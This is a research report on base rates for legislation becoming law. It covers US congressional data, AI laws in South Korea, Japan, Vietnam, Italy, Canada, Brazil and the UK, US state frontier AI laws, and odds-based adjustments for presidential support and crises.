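The share of bills that become law roughly doubles when the count includes bills inserted into other laws. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such bills hitchhikers. They used software similar to a plagiarism detector to search two decades of legislation for complete bills that Congress had inserted into other bills. Their summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018), reports that about half of all bills that become law do so as hitchhikers.

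According to the same summary, members of a typical Congress introduce 10,000 bills and enact 300, or 3 percent. Adding roughly 300 hitchhikers raises the rate to 6 percent. This is probably still too low, because the researchers left out cases in which leaders used only part of a bill or revived text from an earlier Congress.

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows how misleading a bill's number can be. The bill was originally seven pages long and concerned mortgage help for military personnel. Senators replaced its text, and the final law was 900 pages long. Researchers traced hundreds of the law's sections to other bills, including a Republican proposal on nursing homes, although no Republican voted for the law.

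Hitchhiking has become more common since. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's 30-year study, *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, concludes that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Volden and Wiseman found the same trend among Senate bills that got past committee. The number absorbed into other measures rose from 36 in the 115th Congress to 102 in the 117th, but bills enacted on their own still outnumbered them. The two results are compatible if many absorbed bills never left committee.

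*Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) reports that the 116th and 117th Congresses each enacted a record volume of text, although they passed fewer individual laws than mid-twentieth-century Congresses. A low count of laws therefore does not mean that Congress has stopped legislating. A useful forecast estimates whether a proposal's main provisions will become law under any bill's title.

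### The record of 150 federal AI bills

A widely repeated figure for AI legislation also comes from a count of introduced bills. *From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, was presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It collected 150 AI bills from Congress.gov, covering 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by subject and by the point at which each one stopped.

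| Where the bill stopped | Bills |
|---|---|
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| Placed on a chamber's calendar but not taken up | 13 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Declined | 1 |
| Passed | 3 |

None of the three bills that passed concerned AI safety. The researchers report that 4.23 percent of AI bills either passed or failed by a decision, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills. They call this share the "action rate." *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on the gap between AI development and regulation, repeats the 4.23 percent figure.

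That figure does not match the poster's own counts. The poster lists three bills as passed and one as declined, which together are 2.7 percent of 150. Its categories also add up to 146, leaving four bills unexplained. A forecaster should use the count of three enactments in 150 bills, or 2 percent. That is close to the rate for all bills, so it is not evidence that Congress treats AI bills much worse than others.

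Khan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of which bills stalled. They concluded that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, and suggested that wider coalitions lead to longer debate. The evidence is weak. They tested twelve factors and said they corrected for multiple testing, which would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The p-value for sponsors was 0.027, which misses that threshold unless the p-value had already been adjusted. Sponsors may also gather more names for bills that have little chance of a vote, because a long list is then the main thing they can achieve.

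The dataset has the same problems as any count of bills. Bills introduced in 2025 were pending rather than failed, because they could still pass until January 2027. A count can also miss bills whose text became law as part of another bill. The National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation, so a search for enacted AI bills could overlook it. It is not a precedent for a frontier AI law, because it put no safety duties on developers. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues in the same research group, reports that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

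### Binder's gridlock scores

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, starts from public issues instead of bills. *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) extends a measure of congressional deadlock she developed in the 1990s to cover every Congress from 1947 to 2012.

She took the agenda from the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times*, which give the newspaper's official opinion. She listed every legislative issue in the editorials and called an issue salient if at least four editorials in one Congress discussed it. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to check whether Congress and the president had acted on each issue before that Congress ended.

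Gridlock score = salient issues without a law ÷ all salient issues

In the 112th Congress of 2011–2012, 71 percent of salient issues ended in deadlock, which tied with 1999–2000 as the highest share since the Second World War. In 2001–2002 the share was only 34 percent. Eight of the 35 salient issues in that Congress arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight. Excluding those eight, just under half of the issues ended in deadlock.

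Averaged over the whole period, Congress failed to act on about 43 percent of the issues with five or more editorials and 54 percent of those with only one. It therefore acted on more than half of the most prominent issues within two years but enacts only 1 to 3 percent of bills, so its apparent productivity depends on whether one counts issues or bills.

Deadlock was worse when the parties were further apart and when the two chambers disagreed. The effect of divided party control was less certain. Deadlock averaged 40 percent when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, but reached 60 percent under unified Republican control in 2003–2004.

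Binder's scores have two weaknesses as base rates for a particular law. Newspapers can write often about an issue that no party leader intends to take up, so a salient issue has less official backing than a project in a Chinese plan. Binder also counts some partial responses as successes, such as the 2012 highway law, which renewed the programme for only two years instead of the usual six and did not secure its long-term funding.

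Loffredo and Yun (2025) apply her method even more loosely in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*. They built an AI agent that searched all *New York Times* articles, grouped them into issues and looked for related laws in each Congress from 2013 to 2024. For 2019–2020 it identified ten issues, of which six had at least one related law and four had none, giving a score of 40 percent. One of the six was technology regulation and privacy, but Congress passed no general privacy law in those years, so this result does not count as a success for comprehensive technology legislation.

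### The priorities of majority parties

For *One Obstacle among Many* (2022), James Curry and Frances Lee, political scientists at Utah and Princeton, compiled a list of what congressional leaders promised from 1985 to 2020. They drew on the opening speeches of each Speaker of the House and Senate majority leader, and on the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities. The list has 284 agenda items, or about 16 per Congress. They used press coverage to decide whether the majority party had got most of what it wanted, some of it or no new law.

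| Outcome by the end of the Congress | Unified government (69 items) | Divided government (215 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what the party wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No new law | 43% | 51% |

Across all 284 agenda items, parties got most of what they wanted about 20 percent of the time. Unified control made such a clear win more than twice as likely, but it made little difference to the chance of getting any law. The difference between getting most and getting some of what a party wanted matters for forecasting a comprehensive AI law, because a leader who promised broad safety duties and obtained only a reporting requirement might appear in the table as a partial success.

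Curry and Lee's 2026 article extends the record to the end of 2024. Majority parties enacted a law on 152 of 312 agenda items, or 49 percent, but recent results have been worse. A Niskanen Center account of their earlier figures covers 265 items to 2018 and gives failure rates of 43 percent under unified government and 49 percent under divided government, which implies 138 or 139 successes. If Curry and Lee did not later reclassify any items, only 13 or 14 of the 47 items from 2019 to 2024 produced a law, or just under 30 percent. Three Congresses are too few to establish a new normal rate, but a forecast made now should probably start below 49 percent.

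The filibuster causes fewer failures than many people assume. Under unified government, it stopped one-third of the items that failed, including those that leaders abandoned because they expected to fall short of 60 votes. Disagreements within the majority party stopped the other two-thirds. In 23 percent of failures, one chamber passed a bill and the other rejected it or did not take it up, and in another 23 percent neither chamber took formal action. Under divided government, the opposing party used the filibuster, the presidency or its control of a chamber to stop 57 percent of the failed items.

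Most successful items also needed help from the other party. In the 2026 article, Curry and Lee found that majorities passed only 14 percent of their enacted priorities over the minority's objections and without significant concessions. They list seven such cases since 2009, all under unified government. Six used procedures that avoid the filibuster, mainly those for budget bills. A frontier AI law could not easily use those procedures, so it would almost certainly need votes from both parties.

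Curry and Lee's measure is the closest US equivalent to a listed bill in China, because in both cases the people who control the agenda commit publicly at the start of a term, sometimes before a text exists. In 2005, for example, Republican leaders reserved the first bill number in each chamber for a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, but never produced a bill. A Commission proposal in the EU is further along, so the closest US figure is the rate for Senate bills past committee, although not all of those bills have the leadership's support.

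| Starting point | Became law | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced US bill | 1–3% | Up to 2 years |
| US Senate bill past committee, 2017–2023 | 31–47% | Up to 2 years |
| US majority-party priority, 1985–2024 | 49% | 2 years |
| US majority-party priority, 2019–2024 | Just under 30% | 2 years |
| Chinese Category I project, 2018–2023 | 54–75% | About 5 years |
| Major EU digital proposal | 50–65% | 3 years |

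The table exaggerates the gap between the US and the other two because the time limits differ. A US priority that fails can return in the next Congress, so its chance of passing within five years is higher than its chance within two. The two-year rate also counts partial successes, which readers must judge for themselves in the rows for bills and proposals.

### Technology laws from first bill to outcome

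Broad rates give little idea of how long a technology proposal can survive before it passes. The next table counts the months for nine well-known measures. Each count starts in the month of the first serious bill with essentially the same aim, even if later versions had different names and sponsors, and ends in the month of the outcome.

| Measure | Scope | First serious bill | Outcome | Months | Congresses | Route |
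|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act | Comprehensive | November 1993 | Signed February 1996 | 27 | 2 | Standalone |
| Children's online privacy (COPPA) | Narrow | July 1998 | Signed October 1998 | 3 | 1 | Annual spending law |
| Genetic non-discrimination | Narrow | Late 1995 | Signed May 2008 | About 150 | 7 | Standalone |
| Cybersecurity information sharing | Narrow, voluntary | November 2011 | Signed December 2015 | 49 | 3 | Annual spending law |
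| CHIPS and Science Act | Funding | June 2020 | Signed August 2022 | 26 | 2 | Standalone, after a first step in the defence law |
| TikTok divestiture | Narrow | December 2022 | Signed April 2024 | 16 | 2 | Foreign aid law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Narrow | June 2024 | Signed May 2025 | 11 | 2 | Standalone |
| General consumer privacy | Comprehensive | April 2002 | Expired January 2025 | 273 | 12 | None |
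| Kids Online Safety Act | Broad, but only for minors | February 2022 | Expired January 2025 | 35 | 2 | None |

For consumer privacy and the Kids Online Safety Act, the outcome recorded here is the expiry of the pending bills at the end of the 118th Congress. Both efforts continued, and senators reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. In November 2026, *Report Card for the 119th Congress* (Ornstein, 2026) credited that Congress with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on removing sexual deepfakes, along with housing reform and "a few other narrow bills".

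The seven enacted US laws took a median of 26 months, almost the same as the 25 months for major EU digital laws. But the EU laws were comprehensive, and only one of the seven US laws was: the Telecommunications Act, which rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Congress has passed nothing as broad for the internet since. A frontier AI law would fall between comprehensive and narrow laws, because it would cover far fewer companies than a general privacy law but put continuing duties on them.

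Six of the seven laws took more than one Congress. Only the children's privacy law passed in the Congress that first considered it, and it covered a limited subject with wide support. Counting by bill number would therefore show at least one failure for nearly every law in the table. The genetic non-discrimination bill passed the Senate with no opposing votes in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote either time. It became law after Democrats took control of the House.

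Choosing the start dates involves judgement. The TikTok bill that passed dates from March 2024, and counting from then would cut the time from 16 months to one. The general privacy effort is also much shorter if counted from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of June 2022 instead of the first online privacy bill that a Senate committee approved, in 2002. The shorter counts would be reasonable for a question about one bill, and the longer ones for a question about whether Congress will regulate the subject.

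The 2022 privacy bill also shows that a bill with strong committee support can still fail. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached the House floor. Its preemption of state privacy laws was a major obstacle, because California's leaders feared that it would weaken their state's protections. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, raised the same concern. The bill had support from both parties and failed largely because the majority party was divided. In Curry and Lee's data, most priorities that fail under unified government fail for the same reason.

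The Kids Online Safety Act got further, passing the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger bill. House Republican leaders were concerned about its effect on free speech, and the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. By Volden and Wiseman's figures, a bill that had passed the Senate had roughly an even chance of becoming law in its own right, and most forecasters would have raised that estimate after such a lopsided vote. House leaders' willingness to schedule a vote would have been a better predictor.

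The table's nine measures were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot give a reliable pass rate. The table omits many less prominent comprehensive proposals, including failed bills on facial recognition and online platform liability. Its two comprehensive cases, one law and one failure lasting more than 22 years, support only the conclusion that broad US technology laws are much rarer than narrow ones.

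### Must-pass bills as vehicles

Three of the seven laws passed as parts of larger bills, and a fourth, on semiconductor manufacturing, was first authorised in one. Congress authorised the chip subsidies in the defence law of January 2021 but did not fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act 19 months later. A forecaster who counted the authorisation as the outcome would have been right that Congress had approved the policy, but the subsidies did not yet have funding.

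The TikTok law shows how a stalled bill can pass as part of a larger package. In March 2024, the House passed a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Senate did not take it up. In April, House leaders gave the owner more time to sell and attached the measure to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Senators who wanted the aid had to accept the TikTok provision, and President Biden signed the package within days.

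Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill solves the shortage of floor time, but it doesn't remove a serious disagreement. The leaders who negotiate such a bill usually avoid additions that could cause it to fail. Congress included the 2022 reform of presidential vote counting in a year-end spending law only after senators had negotiated for more than a year and narrowed the text. Curry and Lee report that the reform was no longer controversial by then. Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act tried to add it to year-end legislation in 2024, but House leaders kept it out.

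This route is open again in December 2026. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Congress must agree on government funding by 11 December to avoid a shutdown and has not finished the annual defence policy bill. Farm policy, permits for construction projects and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress are competing for the same few weeks. An AI provision would need a sponsor among the negotiators and a text that neither party's leaders were determined to block.

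Broad bills are harder to attach to a larger package. Leaders can add a few pages on one company or one kind of image with little effect on the rest of the package. A comprehensive law involves more committees and industries, each of which may demand changes, and one that preempts state law also affects every state with its own rules. Forecasters should therefore give a narrow AI measure a higher chance of passing as a rider than a comprehensive one. They should also check whether a forecasting question requires a particular bill to pass or also counts the same duties enacted in another law.

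## AI laws already passed, stalled or abandoned in other jurisdictions

The closest precedents for a new AI law are the general AI laws that other governments have promised or introduced. Four of seven well-known national proposals outside China, the EU and the US Congress have passed. Only South Korea's law puts safety duties specifically on developers of the most capable models, and it took the longest of the four.

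### Seven national proposals

For laws that passed, the table counts time up to the legislature's final vote, because signature or promulgation followed within weeks. Where the government made no clear promise before the first bill, the table uses the date of that bill as the agenda date.

| Country | Agenda date | Introduction of latest version | Outcome | Months from agenda date | Months from introduction |
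|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | July 2020 | Mid-2024 | Passed 26 December 2024 | 53 | About 7 |
| Japan | December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | Passed 28 May 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 29 September 2025 | 27 November 2025 | Passed 10 December 2025 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Italy | April 2024 | May 2024 | Passed 17 September 2025 | 17 | 16 |
| Canada | June 2022 | June 2022 | Expired 6 January 2025 | 31 | 31 |
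| Brazil | February 2020 | May 2023 | Pending in July 2026 | 77 so far | 38 so far |
| United Kingdom | 17 July 2024 | None | No bill by December 2026 | 29 so far | Not started |

Four of the seven laws passed, or 57 percent. Laplace's rule puts the passage rate at 56 percent, with a 90 percent interval from about 29 to 81 percent, so the sample gives only a rough idea of how often such laws pass.

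The four enacted laws took a median of 11 months from the agenda date and 5 from introduction. As with the EU's digital laws, these medians leave out the slow cases. The estimated share of proposals enacted (the cumulative incidence) is 43 percent at both 24 and 48 months after the agenda date. It first passes 50 percent at month 53, when South Korea's law raises it to 62 percent. Counting the British promise as dropped instead of pending lowers the 62 percent to 57 percent.

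### Three quick laws

Japan's government set up an AI council in May 2023 and a study group on AI regulation in summer 2024. The study group's draft report of 26 December 2024 is the closest equivalent to an agenda date in the legislative history by the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025). The cabinet submitted a bill two months later. The lower house passed it on 24 April 2025 and the upper house on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert.

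The Japanese law gave companies little to oppose. Its only duty on businesses is to cooperate with government policy measures, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, and it has no monetary penalties. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a "fundamental law", which sets basic policy and leaves specific rules to later statutes. It is therefore not a comprehensive technology law as defined here, and a Japanese law with real duties for developers would have to go through the legislative process from the start.

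Vietnam moved even faster, with a law that does impose duties. The science ministry consulted the public for three weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the National Assembly adopted the law 13 days after its introduction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Support from the Communist Party's leaders helps explain the speed. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) quotes a description of the law as an "urgent requirement" for carrying out resolutions of the Politburo, the party's leading body. But China's leaders have also endorsed an AI law, and their government has not published a draft, so one-party rule alone does not ensure quick enactment.

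Vietnam also had existing texts to draw on. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* points out that much of its law comes from the EU AI Act. The assembly had also passed an AI framework in mid-2025 as part of a law on the digital technology industry, and Le and Do report that the government drafted a replacement within three months. If we count from November 2024, when the bill for the industry law reached the assembly, Vietnam took 13 months instead of two, and the median for the four enacted laws rises from 11 months to 15.

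Baker McKenzie (2026) found that the law passed with vague provisions that the government still had to clarify. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. The law's main duties concern high-risk uses of AI rather than the development of the most capable models.

Italy's cabinet approved an AI bill in April 2024, and parliament passed it 17 months later. The law sets rules for AI in medicine, employment and the courts, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. The EU AI Act already applied to frontier developers in Italy and had settled the hardest questions, so the government could leave those out of its bill. The Italian law adds no safety duties to the Act.

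### South Korea's second attempt

South Korea's AI Basic Act took seven months to pass, or 53 if the count includes earlier failed bills. Legislators first tabled such a bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven bills into one, but human rights groups objected to its principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. The merged bill stalled and expired with that National Assembly in May 2024.

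The next Assembly took up the subject again within weeks. Its science committee combined 19 new bills and approved the result unanimously on 26 November 2024, and the full Assembly passed it a month later, according to the law firm Yulchon. Between those votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The bill still passed with 260 of 264 votes, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agreement did not depend on the crisis, because the committee had approved the bill before it began.

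Seven months is a fair precedent for a country where legislators have already debated a full text for years. A country that has only recently promised a law is closer to where South Korea was in 2020. Counting bills is misleading here, as it is in Congress, because one law that came from 19 bills looks like a pass rate of 5 percent.

The Act requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. It therefore counts as a frontier AI law, but a mild one, since its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Assembly amended the Act on 31 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect. The changes included strengthening the national AI committee and creating a legal basis for AI research institutes.

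### Stalled bills in Canada and Brazil

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The text left central terms, including which systems counted as "high-impact", to later regulations, and critics complained that the government had consulted hardly anyone. In late 2023 the minister proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems. A parliamentary committee was still working on the privacy half when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended every unfinished government bill. Because the AI proposal shared a bill with privacy reforms that were also contested, it could not advance faster than they did.

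Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 has come closer to becoming law. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had passed a short AI bill in 2021, but senators thought it too weak and asked a commission of lawyers to write a fuller one. The Senate passed the new text in December 2024. The new bill sorts systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does, and adds duties for general-purpose systems that could cause widespread harm.

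In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on Brazil's AI bill until the two chambers had reached a deal (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill will not lapse with the election, because the Chamber's rules carry over bills from the Senate. Two Brazilian AI bills have now passed one chamber, one in 2021 and another in 2024, but neither has become law.

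### The United Kingdom's promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election but soon weakened this commitment. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech* (Davies, 2024) noted that the programme contained no detailed AI bill.

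Ministers were expected to have a draft ready by the end of 2024. About 20 months after the King's Speech, there was neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

A change of prime minister and a series of incidents involving AI agents have not revived it. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a dangerous tipping point in AI development, but proposed an international agreement. The only domestic bill named in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's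 Office, 2026) is on cyber security.

A week later Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law outright. He argued that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it regulated alone, and that the law should not require independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. That access is voluntary, so the companies that a law would bind could respond by withdrawing it.

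Parliament may still push the other way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. It suggests that the country may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, though the government doesn't have to accept this.

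A small measure is more likely to come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could cover AI cyber risks and loss of control. A government amendment to help officials learn from AI cyber incidents followed on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. But the bill is mainly about essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and an incident-reporting rule for those services would not be a frontier AI law.

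### US state laws

American states have been much quicker. The next table gives times from each bill's introduction, because individual legislators can introduce state bills without any earlier promise from the government.

| Measure | Introduced | Outcome | Months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 8 | Take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut models down, undergo annual audits |
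| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | Signed 17 May 2024 | 1 | Prevent discrimination by high-risk systems; no duties specific to frontier models |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 9 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | 9 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |
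| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 or later | Signed 6 July 2026 | 18 at most | Similar to California and New York, plus annual independent audits |

Four of the five measures became law, including three of the four frontier bills. The three enacted frontier laws took a median of 9 months, whichever start date one uses for the Illinois bill. The table omits California's SB 813, which was a voluntary scheme when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. It offered developers some legal protection if they chose to have private bodies certify their models.

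The nine months for SB 53 exclude most of the work that led to it. Counted from SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, California took 20 months. SB 1047 passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the main transparency duties in July 2025, less than three months before Newsom signed it.

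New York and Illinois also benefited from California's first attempt without having to go through it themselves. Counting from February 2024 for all three states gives 20, 22 and 29 months, with a median of 22. The 22-month median is probably the better precedent for a state or country that has no model text, while nine months is better for one that can copy.

### Why states move in months

State calendars force early decisions on bills, whereas Congress has no comparable deadline for an AI bill until its two-year term ends. New York's legislature normally finishes in June, and Colorado's session lasts 120 days. In Illinois, a bill passed after 31 May needs a three-fifths majority to take effect before the following June. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker said the same day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI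 Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all four states when these measures passed, and none has a filibuster like the US Senate's. The main obstacle was therefore the governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in New York, Kathy Hochul held the RAISE Act for six months until legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

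Borrowing text from other laws saved the most time in Illinois. The legislature largely modelled its law on those of California and New York, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties only for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to American Legal Blogger. Companies large enough to be covered already had to prepare for similar rules elsewhere, so complying in one more state took less extra work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. That standard could help or hinder a federal bill, much as ministry rules could help or hinder a Chinese AI law.

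### Stronger laws are slower and fail more often

Six of the national and state proposals sought to impose more than transparency duties on developers of powerful models: those of South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom, California's SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315. Only the South Korean and Illinois laws passed. The other six proposals had lighter duties for these developers or none, and all passed within 17 months of their agenda date or introduction.

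The contrast is striking but overstated, because sorting the laws by their final text makes it look as if they passed because they started weak, when some were weakened in order to pass. The RAISE Act was stronger when it was introduced, and moving it to the stronger group changes the results to three of seven in that group and five of five in the weaker one. Vietnam and Colorado also quickly passed laws that put substantial duties on businesses, though those duties aren't aimed mainly at frontier developers.

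Even so, a forecast of binding safety duties should start from 38 percent rather than the 57 percent for all national AI laws. The lower figure comes from applying Laplace's rule to two successes in six cases, and its 90 percent interval runs from about 13 to 66 percent. Britain has only promised a law and there is no text, so putting it in the stronger group means judging what ministers intended.

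Illinois provides the best evidence that a strong AI bill can pass. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual independent audits as a significant step beyond the other two state laws. Two years earlier, SB 1047 had also required audits, along with several other new duties that developers opposed. Illinois added audits to a package that two states had already accepted, and delayed them until January 2028. An incremental bill probably has a better chance of passing than one that introduces every strong duty at once.

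Passing a law quickly can also leave disputes to be settled after enactment. Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act in about a month, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while urging legislators to revise it. Legislators could not agree on the revisions, and in August 2025 they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

### Countries missing from the count

All seven countries in the national table had already promised an AI law or had a bill before their legislature. Because the table leaves out countries that did neither, the 57 percent is not the chance that any given country will pass one. If 40 governments could have announced a law and only these seven did, the four laws passed would be 57 percent of the seven but only 10 percent of the 40.

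The list also omits some laws that passed, including Peru's short AI promotion law of 2023 and Kazakhstan's AI law of 2025. Adding these two raises the share to six of nine, or 67 percent, but dropped proposals are harder to find because few countries publish a list like China's.

The state figures have the same weakness to a greater degree. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado are in the table because their bills reached a governor. A proper base rate would also include the frontier safety bill that Michigan legislators introduced in June 2025, and similar bills in every other state. The 80 percent success rate is therefore closer to the chance that a governor signs a prominent AI bill than to the chance that a newly introduced one becomes law.

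## Adjusting the rate for crises, elections and political support

A base rate is the same for every bill in the reference class. A forecast for one bill should also use facts about that bill, such as whether the president supports it or whether a scandal has put its subject in the news. Most such facts justify only a modest change to the rate. The main exception is opposition from someone who can block the bill.

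### Updating the odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance that a bill passes divided by the chance that it fails. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25 (20 ÷ 80). Bayes' rule then takes this form:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of successful bills that had a given feature, divided by the share of failed bills that had it. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

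*The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) covers important proposals that Congress seriously considered from 1947 to 1992 and records the president's position on each. Of the 793 on which the president took a side, 274 (35 percent) passed, so the starting odds are 0.53. The president supported 96 percent of the proposals that passed and 58 percent of those that failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.64. Multiplying 0.53 by 1.64 gives odds of 0.87, or a 46 percent chance that a proposal the president supports will pass.

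A direct count gives the same answer, since 262 of the 564 proposals with the president's support passed. The likelihood ratio is more useful for a bill that starts from a different rate. If the base rate is 20 percent, the president's support raises the bill's chance of passing to 29 percent (in odds, 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.41).

Presidential opposition has a much larger effect. Only 12 of the 229 proposals the president opposed became law, all of them over a veto. The likelihood ratio is about 0.10, which would lower the same 20 percent forecast to below 3 percent.

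Both ratios are probably exaggerated. For proposals that passed, Edwards and colleagues inferred the president's support from the signature, so a president who fought a bill for a year and then signed it counts as a supporter.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the 115th Congress, 31 percent of the Senate bills that got past committee became law in some form, according to Volden and Wiseman. Among all introduced bills, the share is about 6 percent, so getting past committee multiplies the odds by about seven. The 31 percent rate already includes this effect. A forecaster who starts from that rate and then adjusts upward because a bill got past committee would count that evidence twice, raising the forecast to 76 percent.

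Double counting is harder to notice when the same support shows up in several ways. A long list of sponsors, a unanimous committee vote and a friendly speech by the majority leader may all result from one agreement between the parties. Multiplying a likelihood ratio for each would then count that agreement three times. Similarly, the Chinese government's fourth yearly promise of AI legislation adds little evidence beyond the first three.

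The solution is to measure each new ratio only among bills that already share the earlier evidence. For a bill that has cleared committee, this means checking whether long sponsor lists were more common among bills that cleared committee and were enacted than among those that cleared committee and failed. Few sources publish such figures. Without them, a forecaster should use the strongest item in a group of related evidence and give the others almost no weight.

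### Crises

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some but not all led to changes in the law. The table shows how much the time from such an event to a US law can vary.

| Event | Resulting federal law | Time from event to signature |
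|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting, 30 July 2002 | 8 months |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 17 months |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act on financial regulation, 21 July 2010 | 22 months |
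| Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 December 2012 | None until June 2022, after another school shooting | 114 months |
| Equifax data breach, disclosed 7 September 2017 | No general data security law by January 2025 | 88 months without a law |

The fastest laws used work that officials had already done. The PATRIOT Act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. The WorldCom scandal probably affected the timing of Sarbanes–Oxley more than the Enron scandal did, though the law is often described as a response to Enron. A Senate committee had already approved the bill on 18 June 2002, a week before WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July.

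During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund 18 days after Lehman failed, because delay could have caused more banks to collapse. New rules for banks came 22 months after the failure, under a new president whose party controlled both chambers. A forecaster who expects an AI disaster to produce a frontier AI law should use 22 months rather than 18 days, unless a nearly finished bill already exists.

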